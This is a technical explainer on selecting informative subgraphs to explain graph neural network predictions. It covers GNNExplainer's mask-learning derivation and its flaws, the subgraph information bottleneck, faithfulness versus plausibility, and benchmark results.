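# Explaining graph neural networks by selecting informative subgraphs: GNNExplainer, the subgraph information bottleneck and graph stochastic attention

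## Graph neural networks, subgraph explanations and mutual information

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and each node usually has some numbers, called features. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and a social network as a graph with people as nodes and friendships as edges. The output may be a label for one node, a prediction of whether an edge missing from the input exists, or a label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

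A trained GNN predicts a label without explaining it. One remedy is to identify the part of the input that produced the prediction, such as the five bonds, out of thirty, that led a model to label a molecule "mutagenic". The nodes and edges that a method presents as the reason form the explanation subgraph, G_S, where G is the whole input graph and Y is the label or prediction. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, argue that finding this subgraph is useful to scientists because a functional group (a small cluster of atoms with a characteristic chemical behaviour) that accounts for a property can guide further experiments. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, also wanted to help engineers find a model's systematic mistakes before deploying it.

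GNNExplainer (Ying and colleagues) looks for the subgraph that best preserves a trained model's prediction. The subgraph information bottleneck (SIB), from *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2020), and graph stochastic attention (GSAT; Miao and colleagues) build the selection into the model itself. All three methods use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

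### Message passing in a small molecule

Each node in a GNN holds a list of numbers, its representation, which starts out as the node's features. A layer of the network replaces every representation in three steps:

- **Message.** For each edge, a function takes the representations of the two nodes and the relation between them (a single or a double bond, say) and produces a message.
- **Aggregation.** Each node combines the messages from its neighbours, typically by sum, mean or maximum.
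- **Update.** A further function merges the combined message with the node's old representation and gives the new one.

Without its hydrogens, nitroethane is a graph with five nodes and four edges. Two carbons are bonded to each other, a nitrogen is bonded to the second carbon, and two oxygens are bonded to the nitrogen. In a simplified GNN, each atom starts with a vector of counts (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen), so a carbon starts with (1, 0, 0). The message is a copy of the neighbour's vector, aggregation sums the messages, and the update adds that sum to the atom's own vector. A real GNN has learned weights and non-linear functions at these steps, but information passes along the same edges.

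| Atom | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Middle carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (5, 2, 2) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 4, 4) |
| Each oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |

After two layers the end carbon's oxygen count is still zero, because the oxygens are three bonds away and two layers carry information across only two. The part of the graph that can influence a node's prediction is called the node's computation graph. For the end carbon, it consists of the two carbons, the nitrogen and the two bonds between them. Ying and colleagues start from the observation that the computation graph determines everything the GNN uses for its prediction at the node, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph.

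Predicting a label for the whole molecule requires one more operation, pooling, which combines the representations of all the atoms into one. Summing them here gives (14, 11, 12), and a final classifier turns those numbers into class probabilities. Because pooling includes every atom, an explanation of the molecule's label can contain disconnected parts, such as two groups at opposite ends. An explanation of a single node's prediction tends to be one connected piece, since a detached fragment cannot send information to that node.

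To test a subgraph, a method runs the network on a graph altered by a mask. The mask assigns each edge, node or feature a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. A mask is hard if every value is 0 or 1, and soft otherwise. Keeping only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of nitroethane changes the pooled numbers from (14, 11, 12) to (2, 7, 10). The carbons still contribute 2 because cutting a bond does not delete the atoms at its ends. The classifier therefore receives the numbers of a "molecule" with two disconnected carbon atoms, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

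### Why the search is hard

Each of nitroethane's four bonds is either in the subgraph or out of it, which gives 2^4 = 16 candidate subgraphs. A graph with m edges has 2^m candidates, so 30 edges give more than a billion and 100 edges give about 10^30. Even a size limit leaves many candidates, since there are about 17 trillion ways to keep exactly 10 edges out of 100.

Edges act together, so scoring each one separately and keeping the best can miss edges that matter, though it would take little computation. Ying and colleagues point to tasks in which an edge matters only because another path forms a cycle with it. Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough to determine the label, deleting any one bond changes nothing, so every bond looks unimportant.

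A fixed size limit is itself a problem because the informative parts of a graph can vary in size. Miao and colleagues give the example of solubility in water. The groups that make a molecule soluble, such as –OH and –NH2, are of similar size, but the groups that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a cluster of ten carbons and nine hydrogens, and one molecule may carry several of them in different places. A limit of five edges would be more than one molecule needs and too few for another. This is the reason for limiting the information in the subgraph instead of its size.

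### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data set holds 100 different molecules, 50 mutagenic and 50 harmless. Entropy measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the molecule:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Two equally likely classes give H(Y) = 1 bit. Now suppose that 40 of the mutagenic molecules contain a nitro group and 10 of the harmless ones do, and let Z be the yes-or-no answer to "is there a nitro group?". Among the 50 molecules with the group, 80% are mutagenic, and the entropy of an 80/20 split is 0.722 bits. The 50 without it split 20/80, which gives the same figure. The uncertainty that remains once Z is known, H(Y|Z), is therefore 0.722 bits, and the mutual information is the reduction:

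I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits

So a rule that is right four times out of five removes little more than a quarter of the uncertainty.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero when the two agree, never negative, and not symmetric. From an 80/20 split to a 50/50 split it is 0.278 bits; in the other direction it is 0.322. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the actual joint distribution of Z and Y and the one they would have if they were independent. In the example the four combinations have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, independence would make each of them 0.25, and the sum again comes to 0.278. (Machine-learning code mostly uses natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats.)

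All these quantities are averages over a population of graphs. Mutual information is therefore undefined for one molecule with one label, which makes it difficult to use for explaining a single prediction.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of relevant information. Speech was one of their examples. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps the words. What makes this good compression is that somebody cares about the words; a person trying to identify the speaker would have to keep something else. Their solution was to let a second variable, Y, decide what is worth keeping from the input X. In the form that the graph literature uses, the compressed version Z should

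maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The first term rewards whatever Z reveals about the label. The second charges for everything Z retains about the input, relevant or not, and β sets the price. The 100 molecules show what the price does. Compare a Z that is always the same, the nitro answer from above, and a Z that keeps the whole molecule:

| What Z keeps | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.2 | Score at β = 0.5 |
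|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nitro group, yes or no | 0.278 | 1 | 0.228 | 0.078 | −0.222 |
| The whole molecule | 1 | 6.644 | 0.668 | −0.329 | −2.322 |

Of these three, the whole molecule scores best when β is below about 0.128, the nitro answer scores best between 0.128 and 0.278, and keeping nothing scores best above that. The whole molecule has a perfect prediction term because all 100 molecules are different, so a molecule's identity determines its label. This would be true even if the labels were random. The compression term penalises this kind of memorising. When β is 1 or more, keeping something never scores higher than keeping nothing, because Z comes from X alone and cannot contain more information about Y than it retains about X.

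In the original paper, Tishby and colleagues attach β to the other term and minimise I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), so their β is the reciprocal of the one in the graph papers. A large β therefore means more detail in their paper and more compression in the graph papers.

A graph version has to settle what Z is. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck*, took it to be the network's internal representation of the nodes. They wanted models that withstand an attacker who tampers with edges or features, and under such attacks their two models improved classification accuracy by up to 31.3% and 34.0%. But the thing they compress is a list of numbers, and nobody can draw that on a molecule. Yu and colleagues compress the graph to a subgraph instead:

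maximise I(G_S;Y) − β I(G_S;G)

The subgraph version outputs a piece of the input that a chemist can look at, and it is the version relevant to explanation. Both groups called their principle the graph information bottleneck, which causes some confusion. *Discrete Curvature Graph Information Bottleneck* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps that name for the work of Wu and colleagues and calls the subgraph version SIB.

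### Post-hoc explainers and self-explainable models

Post-hoc explainers, such as GNNExplainer, explain a trained model without changing it. Self-explainable models, such as SIB and GSAT, have two parts that train together: an extractor, which scores edges or nodes to select a subgraph, and a predictor, which makes a prediction from that subgraph.

Post-hoc explanation is practical because it applies to models already in use and cannot reduce their accuracy. Miao and colleagues object that the frozen predictor learned from whole graphs and may do badly on fragments such as the stray carbons of nitroethane. A self-explainable model avoids that mismatch because its predictor trains on the selected subgraphs. It also seems to guarantee that the subgraph is the reason for the prediction, since the predictor receives nothing else.

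Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against that inference in language processing, where researchers had treated attention weights as built-in explanations and later work had cast doubt on them. They advised treating inherent interpretability as a claim and testing it in the same way as any post-hoc method. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, supported this warning for graphs by showing that many self-explainable GNNs can reach the lowest achievable error while displaying subgraphs that have nothing to do with how they infer the label.

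### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and in practice it often means agreement with human annotations. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may then be the worst outcome.

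*GNNInterpreter* (2022) gives an example in which the explanation that looks right to people and the one that accurately describes the network seem to differ. The method generates artificial graphs that a trained GNN treats as typical of a class. One class had as its motif (a small fixed pattern of nodes and edges) four nodes that all connect to one another, but the generated graphs did not match it. Based on their shared features, the network was probably checking that every node had three neighbours of a different colour. A cube whose opposite corners share a colour passes this check but contains no such group of four. If so, an explanation that outlined the four-node motif would convince a human judge but misdescribe the network.

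Researchers usually evaluate explanations by interpretation AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the annotated explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it, so 50% is chance. Suppose the annotators of nitroethane marked the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and a method gives those bonds 0.9 and 0.6, the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.7 and the carbon–carbon bond 0.1. The annotated bond scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 75%. If the GNN in fact relied heavily on the carbon–nitrogen bond, the method was right to score it highly, but doing so lowered its AUC, because interpretation AUC measures plausibility, or agreement with the annotators.

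Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want no human annotation in tests of faithfulness. Testing without it is harder, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, attributes the difficulty to the shortage of known correct explanations outside synthetic data. Synthetic data only partly solves this, because researchers know how they made the label, but a network can arrive at the same label in a different way. Tests of faithfulness therefore alter the graph and record how the prediction changes, though Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that the existing metrics do not always agree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

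### The shared test sets

Four data sets recur in this literature. The descriptions follow Miao and colleagues, who used all of them.

| Data set | Graphs | Label | Annotated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | A random base graph with one motif attached | House or five-node cycle | The motif |
| Mutag | Molecules | Mutagenic or not | NO2 and NH2 groups in mutagenic molecules |
| MNIST-75sp | Images of handwritten digits, cut into patches | The digit | Patches with nonzero pixels |
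| Spurious-Motif | A tree, ladder or wheel with a motif attached | Cycle, house or crane | The motif |

BA-2Motifs is easy, and ordinary GNNs classify it almost perfectly. (BA stands for Barabási–Albert, a method for growing random graphs.) On Mutag, the interpretation score covers only mutagenic molecules that contain one of the two groups, since only these have annotations, so it doesn't test explanations of why a model calls a molecule harmless. MNIST-75sp has explanations of different sizes, which makes it a good check on methods that assume a fixed size. Its annotation is debatable, though, because a gap in the ink is part of what separates a 3 from an 8, and a model that used the blank patches would score lower for it.

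Spurious-Motif deliberately includes a misleading correlation between the label and the base graph. The motif alone determines the label, but in the training data each label is paired with one particular base with probability b and with each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. At b = 1/3 the base and the label are independent. At b = 0.9 a classifier that used only the base would be right on 90% of the training graphs but only 33% of the test graphs, where the pairing is random. The label has 1.585 bits of entropy, and its mutual information with the base in training is 0.085 bits at b = 0.5, 0.40 at b = 0.7 and 1.02 at b = 0.9.

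Miao and colleagues trained GIN, a standard GNN, on these sets and measured test accuracies of 39.87%, 39.04% and 38.57% as b increased. GIN may simply be poor at recognising these motifs rather than relying on the base, since its accuracy is nearly as low at b = 0.5, where the base carries very little information about the label. PNA, an architecture that combines several kinds of aggregation, reached 68.15% at b = 0.5 and 61.40% at b = 0.9.

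Two collections of molecules are called "MUTAG". The older has 188 compounds. The other, which many authors call Mutagenicity, has 4,337, and Ying and colleagues used it under the name MUTAG. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) treats MUTAG and Mutagenicity as separate data sets. Checking the number of molecules before comparing scores across papers avoids confusing the two.

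## GNNExplainer: learning a mask for one prediction

GNNExplainer, a post-hoc method by Ying and colleagues, explains a single prediction of a trained GNN by learning a mask over the graph's edges. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask so that the network still makes its original prediction on the masked graph. The edges with the highest mask values form the explanation subgraph. Explaining another prediction requires training a new mask from scratch.

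### From mutual information to a trainable mask

Nobody can test all 2^m subgraphs, so the derivation turns a choice between subgraphs into a problem that gradient descent can handle. It begins with

maximise I(Y;G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y|G = G_S)

where Y is the network's prediction and H(Y|G = G_S) is the entropy of the class probabilities that the network outputs when it receives only G_S. When the prediction concerns a single node, G is that node's computation graph. The steps from here are not equally sound.

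1. Drop H(Y). The network is fixed, so H(Y) does not depend on the subgraph, and maximising the information means minimising H(Y|G = G_S). This is exact, provided that H(Y) really is a constant.
2. Replace the single subgraph with a probability distribution over subgraphs, and minimise the expected entropy. This is exact too. An average cannot be lower than its lowest member, so the best distribution puts all its weight on the best subgraph.
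3. Assume that each edge is in or out independently of the others. A full distribution over the subgraphs of a 30-edge graph has more than a billion probabilities, but under this assumption 30 are enough, one per edge. They form a fractional adjacency matrix, a table with a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of joined nodes. Such a distribution cannot express "both of these bonds or neither". It can still put all its weight on one subgraph, so the assumption leaves the optimum where it was.
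4. Move the expectation inside, and minimise H(Y|G = E[G_S]). The network no longer runs on many sampled subgraphs. It runs once, on their average, in which an edge with probability 0.7 passes on its message at 70% strength. This step is not exact.
5. Write the edge weights as A ⊙ σ(M). Here A is the original adjacency matrix, M holds one unrestricted number per edge, the sigmoid σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This changes nothing of substance.
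6. After training, remove the edges with low weights. This is not exact either, because gradient descent never ran the network on the subgraph that remains.

The fourth step relies on Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a function with the function at the average. It applies if the entropy is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the edge weights, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true for neural networks. Even for a convex function, the inequality makes the new expression a lower bound on the old one, not an upper bound as they state, and minimizing a lower bound does not guarantee that the original expression gets smaller.

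Convexity can fail even when only one edge varies. Suppose a network computes a score, a sigmoid turns it into the probability of class A, and adding one edge moves the score from −2 to +2. The probability of A is 0.88 with the edge and 0.12 without it, and the entropy is 0.37 nats in both cases. With the edge at half weight, the score is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, so the prediction has higher entropy for the average graph than for either of the two graphs being averaged. Ying and colleagues offer no proof, but they found that with some extra penalties the procedure often converges to good explanations.

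### Entropy and cross-entropy can disagree

Low entropy means that the network is confident. It doesn't matter in what. Suppose that a model with two classes predicts A on the full graph, and compare two subgraphs:

| Probability of A on the subgraph | Entropy (nats) | Cross-entropy with label A (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.91 |

Minimising entropy selects the second subgraph, on which the model is almost sure of the other class, so the result is useless for explaining why the model predicted A. With two classes, the subgraph with the least entropy maximises the probability of the original prediction only if the choice is limited to subgraphs on which the original class remains more probable. Ying and colleagues make the claim without this restriction.

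The loss that they actually run is the cross-entropy with the predicted label ŷ:

minimise −log P(ŷ | G = A ⊙ σ(M))

This loss is the negative log-probability of the original class ŷ on the masked graph, and it ranks the two subgraphs correctly. Ying and colleagues introduce it for users who care more about why the model predicts a class than about how confident it is. Replacing ŷ with a different class gives a mask that addresses what would make the model predict that class instead.

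Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, observe that earlier papers treated cross-entropy as an easily computed approximation to the information objective, and argue that it is a different and better objective. In their analysis of a whole population of graphs, H(Y|G_S) measures how well anyone could work out the label from the subgraph. An explainer could therefore make H(Y|G_S) low by encoding the label, for example with one arbitrary edge for class A and another for class B. Cross-entropy is computed by passing the subgraph through the model under explanation, so an arbitrary code scores badly unless the model happens to respond to it.

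Cross-entropy with a single label favours subgraphs that raise the predicted probability of that label above its value on the full graph. If the model gives A a probability of 0.60 on the full graph, a subgraph that reproduces this 0.60 has a loss of 0.51, while one that raises it to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. PGExplainer, the learned edge scorer from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), instead compares all the class probabilities on the full graph with those on the subgraph. With this loss, the first subgraph scores 0.67 and the second scores 1.85.

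### Whether the quantity is mutual information

Mutual information is an average over a population, and GNNExplainer works on one graph. So what is H(Y) the entropy of?

Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, write the objective as H(Y|G) − H(Y|G_S), the fall in the entropy of the network's output when the subgraph replaces the full graph as input. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, a review, likewise takes H(Y) to be the entropy of the original prediction. This difference makes sense for a single graph, but unlike mutual information, it can be negative. If the network gives A a probability of 0.95 on the full graph and 0.85 on the subgraph, the difference is 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 nats.

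The randomness could instead come from the mask, as in the third step of the derivation, where each edge is included or excluded at random. The sampled subgraph and the predicted class then have a well-defined mutual information. But H(Y) becomes the entropy of the average prediction over the sampled subgraphs, which varies with the mask and so can't be dropped from the objective. Mutual information would also be a poor objective, because it is zero for a mask whose sampled subgraphs all give class A a probability of 0.98. If half of them give A a probability of 0.98 and the other half 0.02, the average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.10, so the mutual information is about 0.6.

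The actual loss is best read in terms of pointwise mutual information, log [P(y|G_S) / P(y)], which needs only one subgraph and one label. P(y), the overall frequency of the label, does not depend on the mask, so maximising the pointwise value is the same as minimising the cross-entropy. The average of the pointwise value over many graphs is the mutual information if the network's probabilities are the true ones, and otherwise a lower bound on it. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) uses the same bound to justify cross-entropy, and proves that under certain assumptions cross-entropy and mutual information have the same optimum in a neighbourhood of one input. GNNExplainer does not sample such a neighbourhood. It seems fairest to say that mutual information motivates the method, but the method computes how probable the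 original class remains on a masked graph.

*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) criticizes the objective itself, arguing that it should count information shared by the subgraph and the prediction only if both also share that information with the original graph. It proposes adding a term that keeps the network's internal representation of G_S close to its representation of G.

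### Penalties and the size budget

Minimizing the cross-entropy alone doesn't favor a small subgraph or push mask values away from the middle, so Ying and colleagues add penalties to the loss. One is the sum of the mask values, with a weight of 0.005. Another is the entropy of each mask value, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so penalizing it pushes the values toward 0 or 1. They also add a penalty, with a weight of 0.5, based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how nodes are joined. They used the same weights in all their experiments.

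The discreteness penalty makes the start of training matter. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, point out that the standard implementations start the mask values at about 0.5 on average, where this penalty has no slope. The other terms in the loss determine whether the first step of gradient descent raises or lowers an edge's mask value, and from then on the penalty pushes it further in the same direction. This speeds up training if the first step was right, but it could make an early mistake harder to undo if the edge's usefulness depends on other edges whose masks have not settled yet.

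The formal statement constrains the search with a size budget, |G_S| ≤ K_M (the paper describes K_M once as a number of nodes and once as a number of edges). In practice, Ying and colleagues apply the budget after training. They look for the highest threshold that leaves a subgraph of at least size K_M, keeping all tied edges. They then take the connected piece that contains the node if they are explaining a node's prediction, or the largest connected piece if they are explaining a prediction for a whole graph.

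Keeping only the largest piece can leave out relevant parts of a molecule. A molecule with a nitro group at each end may be mutagenic because of both, and the mask may give both high values, but the displayed explanation can contain only one. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the largest piece when the explanation should be a single functional group.

### Edges that count against the prediction

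A small example shows what the mask records. A node has three red neighbours, one blue and one grey. A one-layer network adds 1 to a score for each red neighbour, subtracts 1 for each blue one and ignores grey, and a sigmoid turns the score into the probability of the class "more red than blue". On the full graph the score is 2 and the probability 0.88. With every mask value at 0.5 the score is 1 and the probability 0.73. The slope of the loss, including the size penalty, then determines which way each edge moves:

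| Neighbour | Effect on the score | Slope of the loss at the start | Where the mask value ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +1 | −0.264 | Near 1 |
| Blue | −1 | +0.274 | Near 0 |
| Grey | 0 | +0.005 | Near 0 |

Gradient descent keeps the three red edges and removes the blue and grey ones. On the red edges alone, the network gives a probability of 0.95, higher than on the full graph. The blue edge was evidence against the prediction and the grey edge was irrelevant to it, but the finished mask doesn't show this difference.

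He and colleagues prove a general version. If strengthening an edge raises the score of the predicted class at every possible weight of that edge, its best mask value is 1. If strengthening it always lowers the score, the best value is 0, so only the sign of the gradient matters. They ran the red-and-blue task on graphs of 2,000 nodes, with 10 red nodes, 10 blue ones and the rest grey, and compared GNNExplainer's masks with a rule that keeps the edges with a positive gradient. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means that two masks are proportional. When they reversed the target class, GNNExplainer kept the negative evidence instead. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients, so the two runs together recover the direction of each edge's effect, which is lost in a single run.

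It is less clear how far this carries over to deeper networks. The similarity was 0.85 for a four-layer network that predicted each node's distance from the nearest infected node. He and colleagues also varied the edge weights from 1 down to 0 in networks trained on real data. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, so the condition of the proof mostly fails there. They still saw some resemblance between the masks and the simple rule. The theory treats edges one at a time and mostly covers linear networks with two classes. Even so, it usefully corrects the picture of a search through subgraphs by showing that, in simple networks, several hundred steps of optimisation give roughly the same result as one gradient calculation, but without the magnitudes.

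### The feature mask

GNNExplainer can also identify the node features that mattered to the prediction. It trains a second mask, F, with one value per feature, and applies the same F to every node in the subgraph. In the BA-Community data set described below, for instance, the aim is to find the one feature that carries information about a node's role.

Multiplying a feature by zero is a bad way to remove it, because zero may be a meaningful value. Suppose that a feature counts the hydrogens on an atom, that the atom in question has none, and that the network relies on this. Setting the feature to zero changes nothing, so the loss does not move and the feature looks unimportant. Ying and colleagues replace a masked feature with a random draw from the values that it takes in the data:

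X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

X_S holds the real features and Z the random draws. The network receives the real value where F is 1 and the draw where F is 0. In the example it might receive 0, then 3, then 1. If its prediction changes with these draws, the loss rises and training increases F for that feature. The formula keeps the randomness in Z, which does not depend on F, so the slope of X with respect to F is X_S − Z and gradient descent still works. This is the reparametrisation trick, which later methods that sample edges also use.

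A second budget, K_F, limits the number of features, and Ying and colleagues set it to 5 throughout. The edge mask does not use random draws as the feature mask does. An edge with a low value is weakened or removed, even if graphs without it are unlike any in the training data.

### Prototypes for whole classes

One subgraph explains one prediction, and a user may want to know what a network looks for in a class as a whole. Ying and colleagues propose a second stage that combines many explanations into a prototype. They average the network's internal representations of all nodes in the class and take the node closest to that average as a reference. Next they align the other explanations to the reference's explanation. If A* and X* are the reference's edges and features, and A_v and X_v those of another explanation, they look for a soft matching P between the two sets of nodes that minimises

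|PᵀA_vP − A*| + |PᵀX_v − X*|

Once the nodes are matched, each edge in the prototype takes the median of its values across the explanations. Finding the largest subgraph common to a set of graphs is hard, and the method is feasible only because the explanations are small.

Taking the median limits the influence of outliers, but it also removes patterns that appear in only a minority of the explanations. Suppose that of ten mutagenic molecules, six have explanations built on NO2 and four on NH2. Edges found only in the NH2 group have a median near zero, so the prototype shows only NO2. Ying and colleagues demonstrated this stage on ten explanations from one class, and the result included an NO2 group. They wrote that the area needs more research.

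### The original experiments

Ying and colleagues built four synthetic data sets, each a single large graph in which the network classifies nodes. They attached 80 copies of a motif to a base graph, so that a node's label depends on its place in the motif.

| Data set | Base graph | Motif | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Random Barabási–Albert graph, 300 nodes | House, 5 nodes | Top, middle or bottom of a house, or none |
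| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs, with node features | House | The same four, for each of the two communities |
| Tree-Cycles | Binary tree, 8 levels | Cycle, 6 nodes | In a motif or not |
| Tree-Grid | Binary tree, 8 levels | 3-by-3 grid | In a motif or not |

The networks reached at least 95% accuracy on these sets. For each prediction, the motif served as the correct explanation, and the score measured how well a method's edge weights separated motif edges from the rest. One baseline scored each edge by the gradient of the network's loss with respect to that edge. The other trained a separate network with attention, which learns a weight for each edge, and averaged those weights over the layers. GNNExplainer scored 17.1% higher on average, and up to 43.0% higher on Tree-Grid, the hardest set.

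These percentages are relative gains. *DEGREE* (2023), which introduces a competing explainer, reports an interpretation AUC of 61.2% for the gradient baseline on Tree-Grid. Adding 43 percentage points to that would exceed 100%, whereas a relative gain of 43% gives GNNExplainer about 87.5%. That score is 31% higher than the attention baseline's 66.7%, so the headline figure compares GNNExplainer with the weaker of the two baselines on that set.

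Ying and colleagues set K_M to the size of the true motif for the synthetic sets and to 10 for real data. Using the true size did not favour GNNExplainer over its rivals, because all methods went through the same thresholding. It also does not affect the AUC, which depends only on how a method ranks the edges, but it does make the pictures look better. A house has six edges, so a method that ranks all six at the top displays a perfect house if K_M is six edges, half a house if it is three, and a house with four stray edges if it is ten. Someone explaining a new molecule doesn't know which of these they are looking at. The rule of keeping one connected piece also relies on knowing the true explanations, since Ying and colleagues justify it by noting that they are all connected.

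Later reruns were less kind to the method. *DEGREE* ran it with default settings and reported these AUCs, where MUTAG is the set of 4,337 molecules:

| Data set | Gradient | Attention | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 88.2% | 81.5% | 83.2% |
| BA-Community | 75.0% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Tree-Cycles | 90.5% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Tree-Grid | 61.2% | 66.7% | 84.2% |
| MUTAG | 78.7% | 76.3% | 74.2% |

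In this comparison, GNNExplainer beats the gradient on one set out of five. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports averages over ten seeds of 74.2%, 70.8%, 54.0% and 71.4% on the four synthetic sets, in the same order, and almost exactly 50%, or chance, on MUTAG. Both papers present a rival method, which gave little reason to tune GNNExplainer, so their numbers may understate its performance. But the gap between 86.2% and 54.0% on Tree-Cycles is far larger than the spread across seeds. It must come from the trained networks, the settings or the scoring method, so a comparison that reports one GNNExplainer number without those details is not very informative.

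The original evidence on real data was mostly visual. Reddit threads were represented as graphs, with users as nodes and replies as edges. GNNExplainer picked out two or three users who answered many others in question-and-answer threads, and tree-like patterns in general discussions. Both patterns seem plausible, but no annotations exist to check them against.

Ying and colleagues counted it as a success when GNNExplainer marked a carbon ring along with NH2 and NO2 groups in a mutagenic molecule. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* counts a ring in such an explanation as a mistake, because carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and harmless molecules and so do not distinguish them. But *DEGREE* examined one molecule in which the network did use the ring, treating it as a sign of harmlessness by itself and as strong evidence of mutagenicity when joined to an NO2 group. Whether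 marking the ring is an error therefore depends on whether the explanation is supposed to describe the chemistry or the network.

### Masks and gradients for node similarity

Most comparisons involve class labels, but *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (Daza, Chu and colleagues, 2024) studies a task without them. The cosine between the representations of two nodes, such as two papers in a citation network, measures how similar the nodes are. The explanation should identify the edges responsible for that score.

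One study compared GNNExplainer with the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. It used seven graphs and four ways of training the network without labels. For each pair of nodes, the study recomputed the similarity twice, once from the edges that the explanation scored above a threshold and once from the edges below it. The threshold was 0.5 for GNNExplainer's masks and 0 for gradients. If an explanation separates the edges that matter from the rest, the two similarities should differ.

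With GNNExplainer they often did not. On PubMed, a citation network, with one of the training methods, edges above the threshold raised the similarity by 0.136 on average, and edges below it by 0.202. Daza and colleagues summarise such results as effect overlap, which is 0 if the two halves always push the score in opposite directions and 1 if their effects are indistinguishable. GNNExplainer's overlap was between 0.40 and 0.62 in all 28 combinations of graph and training method. Integrated Gradients' overlap was below 0.1 in 22 of the 28, and its highest was 0.49. Edges with positive gradients raised the average similarity in every combination but one. In tests with one of the training methods, Integrated Gradients kept its effects even after Daza and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the edges in each half.

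The result is strong, but the test suits gradients because it measures the direction of an edge's effect, which a gradient gives and a mask doesn't. GNNExplainer trains its mask to preserve an output, not to raise it. The equations also define the altered graph by multiplying each edge by its explanation value, so in the gradient runs the lower half consists of edges with negative weights, which no mask can produce. This may explain part of the clean separation. It doesn't account for the PubMed result, where the edges that GNNExplainer scored as unimportant changed the similarity more than the ones it scored as important.

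### How the method is used today

GNNExplainer remains a standard baseline and comes with PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for GNNs. Researchers have applied it well beyond the original test sets. In genomics, *A graph neural network-based interpretable framework reveals a novel DNA fragility–associated chromatin structural unit* uses it to interpret a network that relates breaks in DNA to how the DNA folds. Spinelli and colleagues run it on randomly chosen nodes while a GNN is training, and adjust the GNN to improve later explanations without reducing its accuracy.

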